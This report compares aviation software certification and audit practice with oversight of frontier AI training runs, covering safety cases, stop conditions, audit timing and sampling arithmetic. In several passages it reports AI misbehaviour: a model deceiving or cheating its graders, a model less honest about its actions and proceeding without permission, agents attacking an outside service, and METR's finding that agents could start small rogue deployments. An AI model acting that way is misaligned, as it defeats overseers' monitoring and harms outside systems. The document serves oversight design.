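In a certification plan, an aviation applicant promises to produce evidence, whereas the writer of a safety case argues from evidence that already exists. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so a safety case can rest only on smaller models, forecasts and the strength of the containment. The start of reinforcement learning is a sensible point for a full safety case because the company then has a pre-trained model it can test, but an oversight scheme still needs a plan for the months before it.

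Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the vetoes but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have them too, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. The reviewers listed all work for the company that wants the model.

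The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI describes safety cases as something it is building towards. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them and that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it had also engaged four outside organisations, whose first assessments would complement the safety cases.

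| Document | Who reads it before training | Who can reject it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation certification plan (before development) | The authority or its designees | The authority | One project |
| Company safety framework | Staff, and the public if the company publishes it | The company's leadership and board | The whole company, until it revises the framework |
| EU code: framework | The AI Office | Nobody has to approve it before a run | The whole company |
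| EU code: model report | Usually nobody, since it comes later | The Commission can restrict the model's sale, but doesn't approve its training | One model |
| OpenAI's safety case | Senior managers, before reinforcement learning | Any one of those managers | One reinforcement learning run |

### A one-page plan for a hypothetical run

Suppose a company intends to pre-train a model for 100 days, apply reinforcement learning for 60 and then let employees use it for 30. The draft below counts days from the start of pre-training. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and a real company would have to justify each one.

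| Item | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Product and use | A general model that writes and runs code. Up to 500 employees will use it from day 161. Public release needs a separate plan. |
| Provisional grade | The company expects the model to help experts find software flaws, but not to break into a defended network alone. It builds safeguards for a model that can. |
| Hazards | The model attacks outside systems during training or testing. It learns to deceive its graders. It exceeds its permissions in internal use. Someone steals the weights. |
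| Forecast | Average prediction error on a fixed set of texts: 1.89 on day 33, 1.84 on day 67, 1.81 on day 100, each within 0.02. |
| Capability thresholds | Twenty unpublished exercises in breaking into a defended network, with ten attempts at each and the best available tools. Forecast: none solved. At two, the company tightens containment. At five, it stops. |
| Evidence before day 1 | The small runs behind the forecast. A report on attempts by the company's strongest existing model to escape the training environment. |
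| Evidence by day 100 | A log of all changes to data, code and settings. Test results from every checkpoint. A safety case for reinforcement learning. |
| Evidence by day 160 | 30,000 simulated work sessions without one attempt at unauthorised access. A comparison with the previous model on every test of honesty and respect for permissions. |
| Stop conditions | Five exercises solved. Any contact with an outside system. A security alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes. Loss of monitoring. |
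| Restart | The head of safety and an outside reviewer both agree in writing. |
| Deviations that need agreement first | Over 5% more computing power. New tools or network access. Changed tests, graders or thresholds. Earlier internal use. Using the model to train another. |
| Deviations to record within two days | Restarts after hardware faults. Changes of settings within ranges given in an annex. |

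The forecast comes from a curve that engineers fit to smaller runs. If *f* is the fraction of pre-training completed, the predicted error here is 1.60 + 0.21 × *f*^(−0.3). The first number is the error that more training would not remove, and the second term shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the model's error is 1.81 on day 67, when the forecast is 1.84. The difference is small, but it means the model has reached its day-100 forecast 33 days early. Since 1.81 lies outside the tolerance, the company would have to revise its forecast and check whether its safeguards still suffice. A plan should treat results that are much better than expected as seriously as poor ones.

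The rule about security alerts is real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An applicant would need to budget for this in the plan, or they would later be tempted to switch the monitoring off. OpenAI's September guidelines go further, in that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

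The test before internal use relies on the 3/*n* rule. After 30,000 clean sessions, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model attempts unauthorised access in no more than one session in 10,000, if the simulated sessions resemble real work. But 500 employees each starting 20 sessions a day would run 300,000 sessions in 30 days, and a model at that limit would attempt unauthorised access in about 30 of them. The company therefore still needs to monitor the model after approval on day 160. The plan counts attempts even when a safeguard blocks them, because counting only successful break-ins would measure the safeguards more than the model. thezvi criticised OpenAI's guidelines for leaving this out.

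The company should also decide before the test what happens if the model fails it. A model that attempts unauthorised access only once in 100,000 sessions, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about one test in four by chance. If the plan allows one repeat, this model would pass 93% of the time, but the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit would rise from 5% to about 10%. An authority might accept that trade-off, provided it does so before anyone sees a result.

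On day 0, the authority would agree that this evidence, if it turns out as promised, is enough for the company to decide on internal use, not that the model is safe. Inspectors would still need to check the evidence at set points during the 190 days, and someone would need the legal power to reject the plan.

### How plans go wrong

A plan can fail because nobody can tell when the company has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves the company to judge what is sufficient. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI's Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the framework halts development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but that this standard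 has never been published. The post calls this circular. Even if OpenAI followed the procedure exactly, outsiders would not know what safeguards it had required of itself.

A threshold of five exercises out of twenty means little until the company states how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and who keeps the exercises secret. The plan should settle these questions, along with how to count cheating, which greatly affected the result in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. However, Salvador warns that a list of highly specific requirements can miss an important risk and still give an illusion of safety, and suggests that early versions should lean towards broader principles. A sensible compromise is to use numbers for the stop conditions and let reviewers judge the overall argument.

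Companies can also change a plan once they know the results. In August 2026, with its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules while preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The changes OpenAI described at the time tightened its controls, and a company that discovers a weakness should not have to wait for a new project to fix it. OpenAI also used the delay to collect evidence from smaller runs before going ahead with the large one, which is close to what a reviewer of the plan would have asked for. But OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the new rules, so it could also have loosened them.

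Unannounced changes to the testing are harder to notice than a new policy. Suppose the engineers test ten versions of the model, each of which attempts unauthorised access once in 10,000 sessions on average, exactly at the limit. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without an attempt, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company reports only that version's test, the authority sees apparently strong evidence that the rate is below the limit. The plan therefore needs to state how many tests the company may run, and the company has to report all of them.

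The hardest failures are those that nobody forecast. Scaling curves predict the average error quite well, but as Salvador acknowledges, they do not necessarily reveal abilities that will appear suddenly. A tolerance range catches surprises only in the quantities that the company measures. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead without asking for permission. A plan with thresholds only for dangerous abilities would have missed both problems. OpenAI found them through internal testing, and the draft above includes a comparison with the previous model to catch such problems.

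No list of hazards will be complete, and thezvi worries about OpenAI's reliance on enumerating them. OpenAI's guidelines do include pre-mortems, written dissents in which people assume the run has gone badly and explain how. The company could ask for these from staff outside the training team and attach them to the plan. It could also reserve part of its testing budget for an open-ended search for behaviour the plan doesn't mention, and commit to pausing if the search finds something its safeguards were not built for. All this takes time, which may be the scarcest resource. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left in 2026, called for "careful, time-consuming planning" of the kind used at nuclear plants, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wrote that the company was instead springing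 from one launch to the next.

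## Choosing when auditors inspect and how much they sample

An agreed plan helps only if someone checks that the company follows it. An authority has too few people to read every record or watch a project every day, so it has to choose when to visit and which evidence to examine. Aviation has had conventions for both choices since the 1990s. AI oversight has no settled conventions yet, although researchers made detailed proposals in 2026 and METR tried one approach at four companies.

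### What happens at the four stage audits

The FAA described the four stage audits in the 2003 edition of its guidelines. That edition combined notices the agency had issued since 1998 and cited a 1998 job aid on conducting software reviews. Each audit begins only when certain material exists.

| Stage audit | What must exist first | What auditors open |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans and coding standards that the company has reviewed, corrected and put under version control | The plans, the safety assessment, records of the company's own quality checks |
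| Development | Typically at least half of the requirements, design and code, already reviewed by the company | Requirements, design, code, problem reports, version records |
| Verification | Finished development data, and typically at least half of the test data | Test cases, test procedures, results, a description of the test environment |
| Final | The final build, complete test results, and the company's own check that the records match the product | The Software Accomplishment Summary, the index of versions, all problem reports |

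One half is a rule of thumb for what the FAA calls a "representative portion" of the data. At that point, auditors can see how the team works in practice, and the team can still apply any corrections to the other half. The FAA required documents to be mature enough for a reasonable review, but did not require all of them to be complete.

The 2003 guidelines give the company plenty of warning before a visit. The leader of the audit team contacts the company at least six weeks ahead. A letter follows at least four weeks ahead, listing the objectives the team will assess and suggesting that the company assess itself first. Auditors can do some of the work at their desks, but a visit lets them question the programmers and see the test equipment.

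Auditors mainly judge the work produced so far from a sample of records chosen to represent it. They typically follow one requirement through to the code and the test results. Suppose the requirement is that the autopilot must disengage within 200 milliseconds of losing the altitude signal. The signal arrives 50 times a second, so the low-level requirement is to disengage after ten missed readings. The auditor finds that the code disengages only after eleven, which takes 220 milliseconds. The test cuts the signal for a second and checks only that the autopilot has disengaged by the end, so the program passes.

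This mistake is easy to fix, but the code review and the test both missed it. Finding out why is more important than the fix, because the same reviewers and style of testing cover the rest of the program. So the auditor checks who approved the code and the test, and whether that person was independent of the programmer.

The 2003 guidelines divide problems into two grades. A "finding" is a failure to show that the project meets an objective, which is almost the opposite of a "compliance finding" despite the shared word. An "observation" is a suggestion for improving the process, which the applicant can ignore and still get approval. The late disengagement would be a finding, while a confusing review form would be an observation.

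On the last day, the team presents its findings to the applicant, who may take several days to respond. The written report is due within six weeks and lists what each side has to do. The team reviews progress on earlier actions at the next visit. The applicant has to deal with everything outstanding before certification. The auditors record the exact version of each item they read and how they reached each finding, so that someone else could reconstruct their reasoning years later.

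### How much the authority inspects itself

The FAA's 2003 guidelines set three levels of FAA involvement. At the high level, the FAA received all the plans, delegated little and made at least two visits. At the medium level, it made at least one visit and did most of its document review at a desk. At the low level, it might not visit at all, and designees could approve almost everything.

The inspectors' involvement depended first on the software level. Level D projects got low involvement, and Level A projects got medium or high. To decide between these, inspectors scored the project on 25 criteria, such as the company's experience, its past problems, the complexity of the system and the workload of the designees. A higher score meant less inspection, and a Level A project got high involvement unless it scored more than 130.

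The maximum score is 212, but only 42 of those points depend on the system and how the company is building it, and novelty accounts for 10. The quality of the designees is worth 55. A company with a perfect record and excellent designees would therefore score 170 even with the most complex and novel system, and would get only medium involvement. To prevent this, the FAA made an exception for Level A or B projects that raised questions of policy, for example because they used new technology. Involvement in those projects was normally high whatever the score. Every frontier model would fall under such an exception, so an AI authority that copied the scoring would rarely benefit from it.

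The FAA also told its engineers to consider their workload and travel budget, since one person could not realistically handle several projects at the high level. An AI authority with few qualified staff would face the same limit, and should say openly which audits it skipped for lack of people.

Europe assesses parts of a project separately instead of giving the whole project a single score. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the applicant breaks its programme into groups of related evidence and proposes how closely EASA should check each one. EASA then decides, based on how likely the applicant is to have missed a failure to comply and how much harm that failure could do. The likelihood depends on novelty, complexity and the applicant's performance. According to Sassofia (2021), a training company, each group is classed as novel or not, complex or not and critical or not,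 and the applicant's performance is rated low, medium or high. EASA left out weights for novelty and complexity to keep the process simple, according to its *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement*.

The result is a risk class from 1 to 4. An EASA memorandum (2024) shows what the classes mean for flight tests of an aircraft's handling. In class 1, EASA takes no part. In class 2, its own crew flies a small number of the planned test points, including those that matter most for setting the aircraft's limits. In class 3, the crew flies a larger subset, and in class 4 it flies a large number. If nobody yet knows whether a feature will affect handling or performance, EASA treats the feature as critical.

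That last rule suits AI well, because dangerous abilities are hard to predict. The European method also lets an authority concentrate on something like a new training environment while leaving routine data filtering to the company. Two other features are worth copying. EASA can change its involvement when new information alters the risk, and it may examine any compliance data, including data it had not planned to check, so a company can't be sure that a lightly inspected part of the project will stay lightly inspected.

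### Why the FAA deleted much of its own text

By 2017 the FAA's guidelines had grown from 12 chapters to 16. That April, the FAA removed the detailed description of the four audits, including the rule of thumb about half the data and the deadlines for notices and reports. It also removed the chapter on involvement. It explained briefly that it wanted more flexibility in conducting reviews and consistency with a newer agency-wide policy on managing risk. Nothing in the change suggests that the FAA thought the audits had failed.

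In March 2018 the FAA replaced the guidelines with a much shorter edition. The agency dropped another twelve chapters because advisory circulars now covered their topics or it no longer wanted them. Inspectors still visit companies, read documents at their desks, use sampling as their main method and fit their involvement to the project. An appendix still includes the old scoring sheets as optional examples.

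The 2018 edition does not name the four stages and refers to the number of reviews, "if any". In practice, the industry kept the old sequence. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C* (2022) still presents the development review as the second "stage of involvement", after the planning review.

The FAA could delete the instructions because a generation of inspectors and applicants already knew them. An AI authority would have no such shared habits, so it would do better to start with something like the 2003 text, with stated entry conditions and deadlines, and loosen it once both sides have experience. If it began with the flexible version, a company could dispute the need for every visit.

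### Three times to inspect an AI company

An auditor of a frontier model could inspect at milestones in a training run, review the whole company at regular intervals, or inspect shortly before release. Most outside assessments so far have come just before release. By then the model is nearly final and its filters are in place, so auditors can test roughly what users will get. But the training is over, the company wants to launch, and the auditors may have only days, as SecureBio had with Astra.

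Inspections at milestones come early enough to change the run. Auditors can read the logs while the engineers still remember why they made each decision, and the company can correct a faulty grader before the model learns from it for another month. But these audits follow only one run. A developer also has many other checkpoints, research models, customised versions and internal tools, and some may be much riskier than the model under audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the error of overlooking them portfolio blindness.

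METR tested the interval approach in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what the companies were training or releasing. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and supplied confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

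METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means (what agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

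Auditors reviewing a release would probably not have asked this question, which concerns internal use. But no training run, launch or other decision depended on METR's assessment, so an unfavourable conclusion would not have stopped anything. There was also a long gap before the next assessment, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that gap, in July.

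Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would examine management, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automatic monitoring would cover settings that can change from day to day, such as filters and access to tools. This combination is sensible but expensive. An authority that could afford only a few inspections should schedule them for the start of reinforcement learning and of internal use, because the risk rises at both points and auditors have a model to test.

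### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on when the auditors inspect and what they are allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that grade the audit, whereas aviation's software levels grade the danger of the product. They made the cost estimates themselves and call them very uncertain.

| Assurance level | Duration and cost | What the auditors get | What they can still miss |
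|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Remote access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in anything they did not sample; hidden training runs |
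| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

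At level 1, the auditors mostly believe what the company tells them. They can say that they found no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing, but not much about how the company behaves. At level 2, they check the company's claims by repeating a sample of its evaluations, reading the records of release decisions, and asking staff whether the company follows its written procedure. They also use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one in service. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but not a determined fraud.

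At Level 3, everything the company does is assumed to be open to inspection. The auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. Level 4 is meant for situations in which no one can assume the company is honest, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. It would involve rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing and several teams with no shared dependencies.

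Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027. METR's pilot seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. It covered whole companies, not one product, but it covered a single month and depended partly on information the companies supplied.

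### A schedule for the hypothetical run

The draft plan for a 190-day project needs a correction before audits can be added. Reinforcement learning lasts until day 160, and the results of 30,000 simulated work sessions are due the same day. Since training keeps changing the model until then, most of those sessions would test earlier versions. The company should freeze the model on day 160, spend ten days on tests and audits, and let employees start on day 171.

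| Day | Audit | What must exist first | What the auditors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | Planning | A plan that the company has reviewed and corrected | Every small run behind the forecast; the report on escape attempts |
| 67 | Pre-training | The day-67 forecast check; a complete log of changes | 149 entries in the log |
| 98 | Entry to reinforcement learning | A full draft of the safety case; working containment | The containment, which the auditors try to break; the checkpoint tests |
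| 130 | Reinforcement learning | Thirty days of graded attempts | 149 random attempts, plus the highest-scoring ones |
| 165 | Verification | The frozen model; at least 15,000 of the work sessions | Whether the automatic grader catches 149 planted violations |
| 169 | Final, before internal use | All test results; a list of open problems | Every open problem; the exact version that employees will use |
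| 185 | Internal use | Two weeks of monitoring records | 149 alerts that staff dismissed as false, or all of them if there are fewer |

The audits on days 98 and 169 come before decisions, so the company should not go ahead until the auditors have reported. In the other audits, the auditors look for bad habits while there is time to correct them. An authority with few staff could attend the two pre-decision audits itself and delegate the rest. Auditors need roughly level 2 access for this schedule, because level 1 does not include training logs.

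On day 130 the auditors choose some records deliberately. They are most likely to find cheating in the highest-scoring attempts, because a model that has learned to fool its grader will tend to score well by doing so. EASA's test crews similarly choose to fly the test points that set the aircraft's limits. Choosing records deliberately helps the auditors find problems, but they need the random sample to learn how common a problem is.

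### How large the samples need to be

The figure of 149 comes from the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, with records in place of trials. If 2% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 149 has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just over 95%, of containing at least one faulty record. If the auditors find no fault in the sample, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of all records are faulty. The size of the log hardly matters unless the log is small. The auditors would need to sample about 30,000 records to have the same chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

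Suppose the log has 3,000 entries by day 67, and an entry counts as faulty if nobody approved the change or if the recorded settings differ from the ones the engineers used. At 20 minutes per entry, two auditors can check for a common fault by reading 149 entries, which takes about 50 hours in total, or just over three days. Searching for a rare fault requires software, because reading 30,000 entries at the same speed would take 10,000 hours.

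If one of the 149 entries is faulty, the auditors' upper bound rises from 2% to about 3.2%. They should also ask what caused the fault, because an unapproved change made at night during an outage means something different from one made by a team that never asks for approval.

A sample of this size is unlikely to catch a single event. If exactly one of the 3,000 entries records a disastrous decision, the auditors have a 5% chance of drawing it. They need other ways to find it, such as searching the log for changes to security settings or asking the engineers which decision worried them most.

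Spreading one sample over several stages is also risky. Suppose the auditors take about 50 records each from pre-training, reinforcement learning and testing, and a fault affects 2% of the records in only one of those stages. They have about a 64% chance of drawing at least one affected record. To raise that chance to 95% whichever stage has the fault, they need 149 records from each stage.

The work sessions are harder to check. The company claims that the model made no attempt at unauthorised access in 30,000 sessions, based on the judgement of an automatic grader. If the auditors read 149 of the sessions marked clean and agree with the grader every time, the same calculation shows that up to 2% of the sessions, or 600, could still contain an attempt that the grader missed.

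A better check is to plant violations. The auditors write 149 sessions in which a model attempts unauthorised access, mix them with the real ones and see whether the grader flags them. If it catches all 149, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 2% of such attempts. Allowing for that miss rate barely changes the company's limit of one attempt in 10,000 sessions. But the planted attempts have to resemble what this model would really do, so the auditors should base some of them on earlier incidents and keep all the planted sessions secret from the company.

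### Overlapping stages, slow reports and chosen samples

The stage audits assume that a project has recognisable stages. AI training often doesn't, since several models can branch from one checkpoint and staff may use an early version while a later one is still being trained. A company could truthfully say that the model on the audit schedule has not reached internal use while employees work with another model from the same checkpoint. It is safer to tie the audit to an event, such as the first time any version gets access to the company's code, regardless of what the company calls the stage.

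Even when the model is the right one, its tools, filters and other surroundings can change after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They suggest that an audit result should state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and become invalid when these change materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. FAA inspectors confirm the version used in official tests by watching the company load it or checking the loading records. An AI auditor could make the same check on day 170 using a digital fingerprint of the weights and a copy of the instructions, filters and tool permissions.

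Aviation's timetable would be too slow. If the auditors visited on day 130 and took the six weeks that the 2003 guidelines allow for a report, the report would arrive on day 172, after reinforcement learning had ended and employees had started using the model. Six weeks' notice for the day-67 audit would mean arranging it on day 25. Setting the audit dates in the plan removes the need for notice. The auditors can tell the company about serious findings on the last day of the visit and finish the full report later.

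The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, so faster reports would not have helped. Auditors cannot catch an attack that quick through scheduled visits. The company's own monitoring has to detect such an attack, and the auditors' job is to check beforehand that the monitoring works and that someone will respond to an alert.

The sampling arithmetic assumes that every record has the same chance of selection. If the company chooses the 149 entries, a clean result shows only that the company could find 149 good ones. The auditors could instead pick the entries using random numbers, drawn after the company has given them a digital fingerprint of the complete log. Any later change to the log would alter the fingerprint.

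This does not help if the company never logged something, such as a hidden training run, because there would be no entries to draw. The auditors would have to compare the total computing power the company used with the amount its records account for, and look into any large difference. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult, and expect audits at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust. At level 2, the auditors also have to assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest.

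Selection can also affect which companies appear in a report. METR let participants leave its pilot without public mention at any time before they approved the use of their confidential information. They could also remove details, and METR noted a removal only where it thought it mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR disclosed these concessions, and also that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor central to the assessment. Participants had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the results looked bad. Publishing the list of participants before the assessment begins would show whether any had withdrawn.

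## What auditors can examine when there are no full requirements or traceable code

Auditors of autopilot software can trace a requirement through the code to a test and see where a mistake came in. Nobody can do this with a frontier model, because no single line of code or weight corresponds to a rule such as "do not deceive the user". Aviation has the same difficulty with much smaller machine-learning systems, and its regulators have partial answers for those that do one narrow job and cannot cause much harm.

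### What traceability and coverage can show

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if either of two altitude sensors fails while the autopilot is on. The low-level requirement expresses this in logic as "warn when (A or B) and C", where A means that sensor 1 has failed, B that sensor 2 has failed, and C that the autopilot is on. A programmer writes a line of source code for this, which a compiler translates into object code, the instructions that the processor runs. The team records a link at each step. At Level A, the team must also check the object code and separately verify any instructions the compiler has added that match nothing in the source.

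These traceability links tie each piece of code to a requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, provides a second check. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. For this warning, four tests are enough, although the three conditions have eight possible combinations.

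| Test | A: sensor 1 failed | B: sensor 2 failed | C: autopilot on | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the decision. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, while the number of combinations is 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that can mean 11 tests instead of 1,024.

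If the team had run only tests 1, 2 and 4, the decision would have come out both true and false, which is enough for Level B. But the Level A measurement would show that condition B had never affected the result. Someone would then have to find out whether the testers forgot the second sensor or the programmer added a condition that no requirement mentions.

### How one input can cover a whole network

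A single artificial neuron can make the same decision. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and warns if the total reaches a threshold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 3 produce this decision, because A + B + 2C reaches 3 only when the autopilot is on and at least one sensor has failed. If the last weight is 1 instead of 2, the neuron warns only when the autopilot is on and both sensors have failed.

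Both neurons run the same program, which multiplies, adds and compares. It contains one comparison, so two tests cover it completely, even by the Level A criterion. One test could set all three inputs to 1 and the other could set them all to 0. Both neurons pass both tests. The dangerous one, which stays silent when a single sensor fails, therefore has full coverage and no failed tests.

A large network performs these few operations billions of times with different weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Some frontier models send each token through only part of their weights, but the same code routes every token. Auditors can therefore learn almost nothing from code coverage about behaviour that the weights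 determine.

Traceability also fails for large networks. A person can read the rule from three weights, but in a large network each weight contributes to many behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights. An auditor can trace the multiplication routine to a requirement to multiply correctly, but can't trace individual weights to requirements for the network's behaviour.

Unlike the model, the access controls, monitoring, filters, training program and many of the graders around it are ordinary code with ordinary requirements. An auditor can ask for traceability and coverage of the software that confines an agent during a dangerous evaluation, which would be a good place to start given what happened to Hugging Face.

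### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance for machine-learned components. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise, which means working on inputs that were not in its training data, and be robust to foreseeable variations in its inputs.

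The applicant still writes requirements for the aircraft and the system, but for learned components, a programmer no longer turns them into detailed logic. For example, nobody can write down which pixels make a runway, so a company building a camera system to recognise runways specifies how often the system may miss one, in what conditions, and what data it will learn from.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through increasingly complete tests. EASA's process is a W because machine learning adds another V. In the first V, the team sets the component's requirements, collects and labels data, chooses the network's structure and training settings, trains the model and verifies it. In the second V, the team converts the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, checks that the conversion has not made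 it worse, installs it and tests it against the requirements. The applicant describes all this at the start in a plan that EASA suggests calling a "plan for learning aspects of certification".

The process depends on a defined operating domain, a list of the conditions in which the component has to work. For the runway camera, this might include distance, visibility, time of day and slope of approach. EASA adds sensor properties, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Each of these has a range, and one range can depend on another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a standard table for recording the domain, because developers have had no further guidance on how to record it.

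Once the domain is defined, the team can specify how much data is enough. If the camera's domain has five parameters and the team divides each into four ranges, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and anyone can count the images in each. EASA also asks where the data came from, how accurate the labels are, and how the company protects the files from corruption. The team must divide the data into separate sets for training, adjusting the model and final testing, though EASA may tolerate some overlap for less critical uses.

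The domain also allows the team to put a number on generalisation. If the model misses a fraction *m* of the runways in *n* independent test images, the upper limit on its true miss rate, with 95% confidence, is roughly

*m* + 1.645 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

A model that misses 100 runways in 10,000 test images has a true miss rate of at most about 1.2%. This holds only if the images contain the same mix of conditions as real approaches. The team can check that against the list of conditions in which the model is meant to operate, but no such list exists for a chatbot that people may ask about anything.

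EASA's paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Most frontier models keep the same weights between updates, so they would count as learned. But an agent that keeps notes between sessions can change its behaviour while its weights stay the same. A scheme that requires frozen models should also freeze the agent's notes, instructions and tools, or at least monitor changes to them.

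### What aviation had agreed by late 2026

These methods apply only to aviation systems whose failure would be less dangerous. EASA's 2024 paper initially accepts supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, only at Levels C and D. It accepts unsupervised learning, which has no such labels, only at Level D. Developers may not use a backup elsewhere in the system to justify a lower level for the component. Reinforcement learning, on which frontier models depend heavily, is outside the paper's scope.

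EASA has since moved towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, containing general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the rules of each area of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal in the recent AI deliverables it listed for a conference of regulators in September. The list did include a proposed third issue of the concept paper, dated 3 June and open for comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

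The industry standard is also late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). A complete draft went out for open consultation in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development that month, and the committee's web page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

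The FAA is working from individual projects towards general guidance. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles, such as starting with low-risk uses and keeping existing methods where they work, but does not give detailed certification rules. The best-known project is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning.

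This was an easy case, however, because the software is Level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can supply a reference answer for any input. No algorithm can do this for most of what people ask a general-purpose model. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify more ambitious uses, such as autonomous flight control.

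According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the resulting model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA normally relies on checks of the development process, but for neural networks it wants more direct evidence about the product.

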